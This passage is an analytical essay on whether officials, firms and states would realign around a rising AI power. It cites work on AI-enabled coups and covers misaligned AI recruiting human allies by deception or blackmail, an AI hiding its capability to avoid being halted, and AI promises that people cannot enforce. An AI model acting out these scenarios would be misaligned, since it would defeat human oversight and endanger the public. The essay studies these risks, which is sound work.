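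Meng expects the opposite kind of selection. She thinks leaders who feel safe don't need succession rules, so those most worried about a violent exit should adopt them. Her 2020 book covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2010, and she judged leaders' personal strength by signs such as being a founding president. Sharman reports that stronger leaders in Meng's data tended to have fewer succession rules, though the results depended on the measure. Simple comparisons would understate how much the rules protect leaders if Meng is right, and overstate it if Sharman is right.

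Frantz and Stein tried to address the problem with instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects coups only through its effect on whether a country has succession rules. Such factors are hard to find, because the history that shapes a country's constitution usually shapes its army and parties too.

The data on illness come closer to a natural experiment, because a president's political strength can help him abolish a term limit but can't cure his cancer. However, deciding between Herz and Tullock would require comparing sick leaders who had an heir with those who had none, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's analysis doesn't separate the two groups.

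## The argument that elites would coordinate around a dominant AI

The successors in the historical cases wanted an office that already existed, so elites knew what powers a new president of Kenya or Ukraine would have and could guess how he might use them. But elites who thought that advanced AI would soon determine who held power could have at least three successors in mind.

The dominant actor could be a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, and that takes power for itself. It could also be a company or faction that controls advanced AI, such as the head of an AI developer and a few trusted colleagues, or a state whose lead in AI lets it dominate other states. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats takeover by an AI and control of AI by a few people as separate dangers, because an AI that reliably obeyed its owners would give them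 unparalleled power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that almost all power could end up with a single country, company or person.

Hale developed his theory for human patrons, so applying it to AI is reasoning by analogy. The analogy works best for a company, faction or state that controls the AI, because its leaders would need officials, money and obedience much as a new president does. Elites also have long experience of judging such people. With a misaligned AI, they couldn't be sure that it had any use for what they could offer.

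Elites might also be wrong about which successor they were backing. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power itself, because they would have to trust the AI to do the work and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

### How present leaders could lose the power to punish

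Dependence on someone else's AI could weaken a president much as a term limit does. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI raises a state's capacity but makes its leaders dependent on the systems and their providers. It describes officials who still sign decisions while AI-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. A governor who believed that the tax service and the police needed a particular company's cooperation to act would have less reason to fear the president and more to please the company.

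But a country's present leader may be the person best placed to control its AI. Even dictators now need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a dictator would no longer need these supporters if AI systems that obeyed the dictator did their work.

In the coordination model, AI surveillance could raise k, the penalty for backing a failed challenge. If k doubled from 12 to 24 while b, the reward for backing a successful one, stayed at 4, the chance of victory a network needs before it will back a challenge, k/(b + k), would rise from 75% to about 86%. A leader with such systems would be further from being a lame duck than any president in Hale's cases.

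Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has usually required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could deploy systems loyal to them alone, insiders could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, and a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. A sitting president or a faction that wanted to replace him could use any of these methods.

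*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about dictators, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Its reasons are that a regime can imprison a disloyal official but not a disloyal software agent, and that automation will leave the regime with more redundant and disaffected citizens. The first reason is weaker, because an operator can retrain or switch off a disloyal system more easily than a regime can replace a general, although the regime would have difficulty noticing the disloyalty in time.

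AI could shorten or lengthen the period in which a leader's threats are believable, depending mainly on who controls it. Before elites would side with a company, it would have to become so necessary to the state that the president couldn't arrest its managers. A foreign state would have to be able to protect the elites who sided with it while their own government could still arrest them. Someone who helped a misaligned AI would probably face the harshest punishment if the AI failed, since every government would have reason to treat this as treason.

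### Agreement on who comes next, and when

Advanced AI has no office that could serve as a focal point the way a presidency does. Several companies and at least two states are competing for the lead. An official who sided with the leading company one year might find the next year that he had chosen badly, like the Russians who backed Ivanov in 2007.

Elites all see many of the same product launches, test results and forecasts, which could bring their expectations together much as polls do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws a similar point from Naunihal Singh's research, which treats coups as coordination problems within armed forces, where visible signals of control and expected support influence whether units comply. If one company or state moved clearly and publicly ahead, elites could converge on it without an election.

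The timing would be harder to coordinate. No constitution sets the date on which an AI developer takes over, so a cautious official can always wait another month. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Elites who doubted this assumption would have another reason to wait, since a successor whose progress stalled couldn't protect its early supporters.

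However, a strong enough actor can set a deadline itself. Early in 1945, the Allies decided that only countries that had entered the war against the Axis by 1 March could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) recounts that Turkey, which had wanted to remain neutral, declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February. A state or company with a large lead in AI could similarly offer good terms to everyone who accepted by a certain date.

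A misaligned AI would find this much harder, because announcing its strength could get it shut down. Mohseni (2026) models this problem using game theory in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Suppose people would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and the drawbacks of hiding are small enough, every highly capable AI in the model does better by appearing weaker than it is. This includes well-intentioned AIs, as long as they value continuing to operate.

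A misaligned AI would therefore have to look strong to attract supporters, but looking strong would risk getting it halted. It could approach a few people in private, but none of them would know how many others had agreed, and everybody else would carry on as before. A human faction that secretly made a company's AI systems loyal to it would face the same difficulty, because the better it hid its plan, the less chance elites would have to foresee the outcome and side with it.

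Expectations could also shift power without anyone choosing a patron. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people who expect AI to surpass humans invest less in human abilities. Humans then become less able to compete with AI, which seems to confirm the expectation. This resembles Hale's self-fulfilling prophecy, but it doesn't require promises, threats or a shared date. It also wouldn't give power to any particular successor.

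### Whether a dominant AI would need supporters

A misaligned AI might need human supporters, at least at first. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment once AI was in charge. A rising candidate makes similar promises to governors. The AI's allies could give it access to computers and money, sign contracts for it or delay an order to shut it down.

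*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about what happens when states no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They compare a future state funded by AI to today's rentier states, which get their income from resources such as oil and so have less reason to answer to taxpayers. They are equally concerned about security forces, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. In Georgia in 2003, unpaid police stood aside, but an automated force would not have needed wages.

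This argument is mostly about ordinary citizens, but it also applies to elites. If AI supplied the money and enforcement that a president now gets from oligarchs and regional political machines, the company or faction controlling the AI would gain little from their support. It would need fewer people than Putin needed in 1999, and a misaligned AI might eventually need no human support at all.

Mohseni models when an AI's need for people would still protect them. People and the AI divide a fixed amount of resources, and the AI would be only a fraction θ as productive without people. An AI that did not care about people and had no reason to fear them would give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to keep their cooperation.

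Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as they did before AI. If θ is 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep people's help, so a deal that leaves both sides better off is possible. If θ is 0.8, it would give up at most 20%, so no such deal exists. Making the AI more capable doesn't change this unless it also makes the AI more independent. Mohseni assumes that the AI's dependence on people will end, but new kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing.

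*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of how AI systems spread. An AI benefits from being helpful as long as it may fail and need people to restore it, and people prefer to restore helpful AIs. This incentive weakens as the AI becomes more independent.

However, a dominant power can value people's inaction. Schweller notes that an expanding state that is stronger than its opponents doesn't need active help and may only want to stop others from combining against it. For example, before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France paid several German princes to become allies and settled for a neutrality agreement with the Austrian emperor. A company, state or misaligned AI could similarly want regulators not to regulate and generals not to act, even if it had no use for their labour.

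Elites' support is therefore worth most during a limited period. Joining an AI or its owner brings little reward before anyone expects it to become dominant, and once it is dominant and secure, it has little reason to reward new supporters. Realignment of the kind Hale describes would have to happen between these two points, when people believed that the successor would win but could still stop it. If AI capability rose very quickly, this period might be too short for ministers and business owners to judge one another's intentions.

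### What joining early would be worth

Whether elites would join during that period depends on b, the extra reward for having joined. A successor that made the whole population rich would give nobody a selfish reason to support it early, because the people who had stayed out would be just as rich. The same is true of one that killed everyone. For a network that stands to lose 4 units if the attempt fails, the effect on the threshold looks like this:

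| Treatment after a victory | b | Chance of victory needed before joining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 0 | None is high enough |
| Early supporters somewhat better off | 4 | 50% |
| Holdouts lose nearly everything | 36 | 10% |
| The same threat, but a one-in-ten chance that the winner acts on it | 3.6 | 53% |

A company or state has obvious ways to treat people differently, such as giving some officials, firms or allied governments access to its best systems and denying it to others. It is much less clear whether a misaligned AI would treat people differently. If its aim were unrelated to human affairs, it might have no interest in who had helped it.

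Competition among elites could also keep b low. In Mohseni's model, if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they bid against one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have leverage. In a worked example, a small group with such control stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI has no goodwill toward them. The rest of the population needs its goodwill much sooner.

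The owner of one of the few chip factories might therefore get good terms for joining, while a deputy minister whom ten others could replace would get almost nothing. Patronal politics has a milder form of this, because a president needs many governors and each controls a territory that the others can't deliver.

Mohseni compares people's position with their lives before AI, but an official deciding whether to defect would compare his prospects with those of officials who held out. He could rationally join a successor whose victory he dreaded. Suppose that an AI's victory would leave ministers who held out 100 units worse off and its supporters 90 units worse off, and that supporters would lose 4 units if the attempt failed. Then b is 10, and a minister with no influence on the outcome should join once he puts the AI's chance above 29%.

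If the same minister's support would add five percentage points to the AI's chance, joining makes the outcome he fears more likely for himself too, so he should hold out until the AI's chance without him reaches about 59%. People whose support mattered least would tend to join first, and together they might raise the AI's chance enough to persuade the others to join. The same reasoning applies to a company or a foreign state only if elites fear its rule that much.

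### Promises and threats

An AI whose capability is still rising would have a more severe form of the commitment problem that makes a presidential challenger's promises hard to believe. A "promise" here is a statement about how the AI will behave later, whether or not it has any inner intention. The AI would make the promise while it still needs people, but would have to keep it when it may no longer need them.

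In Mohseni's account of this problem, people get one chance to halt development before AI becomes more capable and independent. They halt it if they expect the later division of resources to leave them with less than they have now. Halting may leave both sides worse off than a deal in which the AI shared the gains, but people can't rely on the AI to honour such a deal once it is stronger. A binding commitment made while people could still halt the AI would help, though it would have to constrain an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it.

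This goes against what Hale's theory would predict. Elites who don't believe an AI's promises have reason to stop it while they still can, rather than seek its favor. They may still fail, because each can leave the risk of confronting the AI to others, whereas joining it requires only a private decision.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) considers the view that strategic surrender is humanity's best way to establish mutual trust with advanced AI, but rejects it as far too pessimistic. It recommends that people demonstrate their capacity for cooperation instead. Either approach might lead an AI to trust people, but neither would enable people to enforce the AI's promises to them.

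Promises from a company or leading state are easier to believe, because its leaders will keep needing officials, customers or allies who remember how it treated earlier partners. This only partly protects new partners, since companies change management, and a state whose army and administration ran on AI would need a good reputation less.

Threats against holdouts also have to be believable. Punishing a harmless official after a victory takes some effort and gains the winner nothing unless other people are still deciding whether to resist. Human rulers always have such people to deter. A completely secure AI might not, so the more complete the victory elites expected, the less reason they would have to expect punishment. In the bottom row of the table, a 90% chance that the winner forgets about holdouts raises the threshold from 10% to 53%.

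### Whether law would let people stay neutral

Where courts are reliable, Hale's mechanism would be weak even if everyone expected a particular AI company to soon become the most powerful organisation in the country. Officials might seek jobs with it and firms might buy its products, but those who didn't would still keep their property and liberty.

Some writers expect law to keep protecting people even from very capable AI. As Mohseni summarises their views, the economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do, as long as humans and AI accept the same laws. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that humans and AI both gain from repeated trade. Their argument leaves out the most capable systems, which may not need anything from humans.

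Mohseni objects that an AI will respect such rights only while it gains more from trade than from taking what it wants, or while the consequences of breaking the law are bad enough to deter it. After that, the law would bind the AI only if someone enforced it, and the enforcer might be another AI, whose own aims would matter just as much. This objection is persuasive about an AI that is already dominant, but elites would make their choices earlier, when human courts and police might still work.

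A company is protected by the same law that protects its rivals. In a country where courts don't restrain the president, he can take over an AI developer before it grows powerful enough to replace him, much as Gusinsky lost NTV. A private company is therefore most likely to become powerful enough to rival the government in a country with strong law, where people have least need to join it early. In a patronal country, the more plausible successors are a faction inside the state or a foreign power. A company could still overcome this problem by growing large under strong law and then gaining control of the courts or the police, which is roughly what an AI-enabled coup would involve.

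Stephen Hanson's objection that committed people accept losses for a cause could also apply especially strongly here. Some officials who would serve any president might refuse on principle to serve an AI. Others might support an AI even when its chances were poor, because they believe AI should take over.

### Joining a rising power or combining against it

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether states join a state that is becoming dominant, which they call "bandwagoning", or combine against it, which they call "balancing". Because the debate is about states, it applies most directly to a state that leads in AI.

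In *The origins of alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt draws on a detailed study of the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 to argue that states balance more often than they bandwagon. He also argues that they respond to threats and not just to power. A state is more threatening if it is strong, close and well armed for attack, and if others believe its intentions are aggressive. A country that led in AI but seemed content with its position might therefore provoke less resistance than a somewhat weaker one that seemed eager to expand.

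Walt accepts that some states side with the state that threatens them. This is more likely when they are weak, can't find allies, or face a war whose outcome is nearly settled. Wikisum's *The origins of alliances*, a summary of the book, adds that states that combine against a threat have their own reasons to stay together, but a dominant state has to sacrifice something to convince its partners that it won't turn on them.

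Randall Schweller thinks Walt's definition makes bandwagoning look rarer than it is. Walt defines it as giving in to a threat and studies only states that faced one, which leaves out states that join the stronger side for gain. Schweller calls these states jackals. His examples include Italy, which declared war on France in 1940 hoping for territory, and Bavaria, which supplied troops to Napoleon in return for a promise to increase its power. He expects dissatisfied states to join a rising challenger and satisfied ones to defend the existing order.

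Some of Schweller's cases closely resemble Hale's. During the War of the Spanish Succession, many Italians did not particularly like either the French or the Austrian dynasty and wanted only to be on the winning side, so they moved to Austria's side after it won a battle at Chiari. Other states join a side because they think it is the "wave of the future". The American diplomat George Kennan worried in 1947 that many people supported communism mainly because they believed it was coming.

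Schweller shows that bandwagoning for gain has been common in European history, but he doesn't count how often states in similar positions balanced instead. Part of his disagreement with Walt is about definitions, since an ally that joins for profit isn't a bandwagoner in Walt's sense. Both could be right if threatened states usually resist and ambitious ones usually join.

Napoleon's defeat shows how states that cooperate with a dominant power can later turn against it. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Spain all tried at some point to cooperate with him. In Schweller's view, the coalition that defeated him would never have formed if he hadn't kept attacking his own allies and neutral states. By February 1814 the coalition had twice as many troops as France. Elites who saw an AI company or a leading state betray its first supporters might likewise turn against it. But they might have no forces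 to fight with if they had let an AI take over their security forces, whereas Napoleon's former partners still had armies.

*Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners* (Campbell, 2014) describes the argument that once a state's power passes a "unipolar threshold", other states give up balancing against it and begin to join it. This threshold resembles the one in the coordination model. If it also holds for AI, other governments would be most likely to combine against a leading state early, while its lead was small and its victory uncertain.

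By Walt's reasoning, a misaligned AI should provoke more balancing than the other two successors, because it would threaten nearly everyone and give even governments that distrust each other reason to stop it. The conditions in which weak states give in could still apply if people discovered the AI's aims only when resistance looked hopeless, and its need to conceal those aims makes late discovery more likely.

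Evidence about states only partly applies to ministers, generals and business owners. A state has its own territory and army and can usually survive for some time outside the winning coalition, while a Ukrainian factory owner could lose everything to one hostile prosecutor. Individuals should therefore be quicker than states to join the winning coalition. But elites inside a strong state also have a government that can regulate or close a company before it becomes too powerful, and states have no similar tool to use against one another.

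They may not use it. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* argues that some states fail to recognise a danger or react too weakly to it, especially fragmented states whose elites are preoccupied with domestic politics. Such elites would not have realigned around a rising AI company or state in Hale's sense, because they would have promised it nothing. But if the company or state only needed nobody to stop it, their inaction would help it as much as their support.

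## What people now do in expectation of powerful AI

No published study appears to have measured whether ministers, executives or military officers would side with an AI system, or with whoever controlled it, because they expected it to prevail. Recent surveys have covered milder questions, such as public attitudes to military AI, on which *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries. In Britain, 666 people rated six uses, ranging from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The average rating was 4.61 on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). But people who want the British army to have such tools are supporting the present state rather than a successor to it.

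The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from people who don't yet have to fear any of the three possible successors: a misaligned AI, a company or faction that controls AI, or a state that leads in AI.

### Forecasts that keep moving

Elites can only move together if they expect the same successor at about the same time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes unusually specific dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

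The main reason for the update was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's models.

The group's dates had already moved several times that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that if progress continued at its recent pace, the final run-up to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further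 change. These forecasts are about different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable. New evidence can move such forecasts by a year, whereas a Ukrainian governor in 2001 knew when Kuchma's term would end.

Forecasts from larger groups have moved too. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who in aggregate gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. Both surveys are now old, and many of the researchers would probably give earlier dates today.

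The November update also leaves all three kinds of successor possible. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, but Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. They also say companies are not on track to align it.

Suppose a minister in the coordination model treats the top of the range, 65%, as the chance that somebody will use AI to become dominant before 2028, and thinks three companies are equally likely to do it. Each company then has a chance of about 22%, so he should join one only if the reward is more than 3.6 times the penalty. He would also be misreading the forecast, which is about what AI will be able to do, not who will govern.

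Lifland and colleagues want people to respond to their forecast by stopping the development it describes. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project's website. This would be the opposite of Hale's self-fulfilling prophecy, because officials who believed the forecast and followed the advice would make it wrong.

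### Ties to companies and leading states

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the clearest example of choosing between leading states. Its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and the company used to work closely with Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was cutting those ties because it could not work with both American and Chinese partners. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it, and the American developer OpenAI is due to use it.

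G42 publicly chose the American side and gave up existing partners, much as a network does when it defects. But it needed advanced American chips, and the US government decides who may import them, so it had sufficient reason to choose that side even if it expected China to win in the end. The Emirates also joined BRICS, a group of states that includes China and Russia, in January 2024, so the country as a whole did not abandon one side for the other. The case would be better evidence of bandwagoning if the Emirates had given up something that Washington hadn't asked for.

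Britain's dealings with AI companies look even more like ordinary business. In July 2025 the government signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on using AI in public services and on investment in the country, after signing a similar one with Anthropic that February. A government that expected one company to dominate and punish outsiders might want to be close to that company in particular. Customers sign with competing companies, although a cautious network that can't tell which company will win might do the same.

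In late 2025, the US Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers that it is building with technology companies at three national laboratories. The largest, at Argonne, will have 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The department may become dependent on its suppliers, as *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns, but it is also gaining computing power of its own. The laboratories have an obvious use for faster computers, and there is no sign that officials chose these companies because they expected them to become more powerful than the government.

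Company leaders still seem to think the president is worth pleasing. In late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and signed a non-binding promise to adopt more safety measures, according to *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026). They may simply have wanted to avoid stricter rules, but they would have less reason to care about those rules if they expected to replace the government soon.

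### People who welcome AI successors

Some people think AI should take over from humanity, or at least that people should be glad if it does. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, set out such a view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no common representative who could stop the change, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to digital intelligence or enhanced humans is inevitable. He said people can choose whether to be proud of these successors as their offspring or horrified by them.

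The successor in Sutton's argument is AI itself. He accepts it out of conviction and doesn't suggest that it will reward those who welcomed it. But his argument begins with a claim about coordination, and an official who came to believe that nobody could stop AI would have a reason to accommodate it even if he found the prospect horrifying. The argument could therefore influence people who don't share Sutton's values.

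*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats an AI takeover as a serious risk but argues that a takeover by one person or a small group could plausibly be worse. Forethought expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would, partly because current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. It concedes that future systems may be less nice, since they will be trained more for economic output.

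The comparison with a random person is misleading in both directions. Someone who seized a country would probably be more ruthless than average, but an AI that seized one would also be unusual, because its training would have gone wrong in some important way. The good behaviour of today's models may be weak evidence of how that system would behave. Even so, a general who accepted Forethought's argument might resist a faction's AI-enabled coup harder than a takeover by a misaligned AI. Both outcomes would be bad, and nothing in the argument supports helping an AI take over.

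According to Gizmodo, a paper prepared for the British government's 2023 AI safety summit described "AI sympathizers" who might help an AI system by giving it the goal of preserving itself. There may be very few such people, but one with access to a developer's most capable system might matter more than thousands without it.

### Leaving the companies

Much of the best-documented behaviour in 2026 went against the expected successors. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and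 put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he stayed at the company.

Coxon objected to private companies making this decision alone, and he also feared a misaligned AI that nobody would control. People who share his fear of misaligned AI have no selfish reason to join the winning side, since b is zero if everyone dies. But this gives them no special reason to resign either, unless they think leaving will make that outcome less likely or they don't want to be part of it.

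Coxon's account of his colleagues may be more relevant to Hale's theory than his own departure. He said researchers see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. They are in a similar position to Hale's honest mayor, who could safely refuse bribes if the other mayors did too. Coxon also described an atmosphere of resignation in which "people have accepted that the whole race is happening". If enough people work on powerful AI because they think it is coming anyway, their expectation helps bring it about.

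However, this is one former employee's account of other people's motives, and those people also have high salaries and interesting work. Anthropic was preparing a large stock market listing when Coxon left, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), so employees with shares had a financial reason to stay, whatever they thought about the race. Leaving then may have cost Coxon money, which would make his stated reasons more believable, though departing employees can often keep some of their shares.

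David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned less than a month later. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company's habit of fixing problems as they appear will fail once autonomous AI systems are involved. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against mistakes. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In the preceding weeks, the company had cancelled its latest model over safety problems and stopped training its most advanced ones. Stopping training is stronger evidence of concern than a statement, because the company risks falling behind.

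Robinson objected mostly to how a company behaves. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he told National Public Radio the "culture is broken". He and Coxon both withdrew support from a possible successor without giving it to anyone else. Their resignations are therefore not the kind of defection that matters for a succession, in which people switch to a rival they expect to win.

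On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work to leave as well (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). He rejected the argument that America must build powerful AI before China, and each company's belief that it must do so before the others. He admitted that staying has real advantages, including better access to information and resources, and said he had once played down the dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved.

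A call like this could solve part of the researchers' coordination problem, because everyone who reads it knows that their colleagues have read it too. But it set no date and included no pledge to leave once a certain number of others had agreed. A researcher who left alone would still expect someone else to take the job. Bengio also wrote that LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he leads, needed people. It aims to build AI that obeys human safety instructions, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero gives researchers somewhere else to go, so ordinary career motives could also help Bengio's side.

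Other researchers wanted governments to act. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on an open letter that called for an international regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches. People give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, so 400 signatures are weak evidence of how many would quit their jobs.

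Some possible successors asked for limits on themselves. Bengio recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council in terms very similar to his own, though he doubts that their actions match their words. A company leader may sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, and may also want rules that would hold back competitors. Contenders for power sometimes accept limits as part of a bargain, as Yushchenko did in 2004 to get the repeat run-off.

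### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its four parts would be that people should be able to direct AI and step in when it goes wrong; that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents; that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and that AI should be used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

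The compact mainly responds to the possibility of an uncontrolled AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a day earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute had warned Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. But Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, and the requirements for disclosure and outside checks would limit the companies.

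This is closer to balancing than to bandwagoning. Britain doesn't lead in AI, but Burnham is looking for allies early, in a group that includes both the United States and China. It helps that a compact against uncontrolled AI directly threatens neither country.

So far, though, Britain has risked very little. The compact is only a proposal, and the government has asked companies to be transparent without saying what it would do if they refused. Burnham also had domestic reasons to speak, since a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. The government still buys AI, too. A country can sensibly buy from AI companies while trying to restrain them, so neither activity shows which side it would take if it had to choose.

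### Obeying a machine in an experiment

Experiments can show whether people will follow an AI's instructions, although the stakes are small. In 2013 Derek Cormier and colleagues asked 27 volunteers to do a tedious task, renaming files by hand, for up to 80 minutes. When volunteers wanted to stop, a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. With the human, 86% kept going to the end, compared with 46% with the robot. The sample is very small, but nearly half of those with the robot continued even though it couldn't punish them, and they may have been obeying the university that had put it in charge.

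The model for such research is Stanley Milgram's work at Yale in 1961–62, in which a human experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) reports that 65% of participants went all the way to 450 volts in the original version, compared with about 10% when they worked alongside two people who refused, and almost nobody when two experimenters disagreed.

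The variations on Milgram's experiment are more relevant here than the headline obedience rate, because they suggest that obedience depends heavily on what other people do and on whether the authorities agree. Officials facing a demand from an AI company might likewise be much more willing to refuse after seeing a colleague refuse. But Milgram's participants were deciding whether to hurt a stranger, not guessing who would hold power next, so the experiments are only a limited guide to how officials would choose between competing patrons.

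Newer experiments separate the influence of AI from that of other people. For example, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) randomly assigned 165 people to a control group or to one of three groups that faced moral decisions with an AI, with an AI that gave its reasoning, or with humans. The human group is essential because people who adopt an AI's answer might have adopted anyone's answer.

Warnings can change how readily people comply with an AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tried to steer people's decisions. Some participants learned about manipulative tactics beforehand, others were warned during the conversation, and a control group got neither. In some versions, participants also had to write something, to make them think. Compliance differed across the five conditions by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.010), but that test alone doesn't show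 which kind of warning made the difference. The study tested persuasion, and a warning that exposes a trick would be less effective against a real threat.

### A choice made under threat

People could refuse without penalty in all these experiments, and *A Matter of Height* (2025) even includes this in its definition of compliance. In that study, a short or tall robot entered the room after participants thought the experiment was over and asked them to answer up to 300 extra questions. But a minister who refused a dominant AI company or a foreign state might lose his office or his freedom, and one who agreed might face a treason charge if the attempt failed.

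The resignations have the same limitation. Coxon and Robinson criticised two powerful companies under their own names, in a country where those companies can't have a former employee arrested for it. Coxon and Robinson could also expect to find other work. In Russia, too, the politicians who left the ruling party most readily were those who could manage without it. AI researchers speak freely under legal protection, but we can infer little from this about what they would do if a company or faction controlled the courts.

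A survey of elites would probably understate support for a misaligned AI or a faction planning a coup while governments can still punish people for helping, because those willing to help have good reason to hide it. Once the AI or faction can punish people itself, a survey would probably overstate its support, because its opponents have reason to pretend to support it. The change in answers could look like a sudden realignment even if nobody's real preferences had moved.

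A laboratory game could test whether people trust an AI's promises less than a human's when the same amount of money is at stake, though not what they would do to stay out of prison. Researchers could use the payoffs from the regime-change experiments, tell some groups that the challenger is a person and others that it is an AI, and let the challenger decide after winning whether to pay its supporters.
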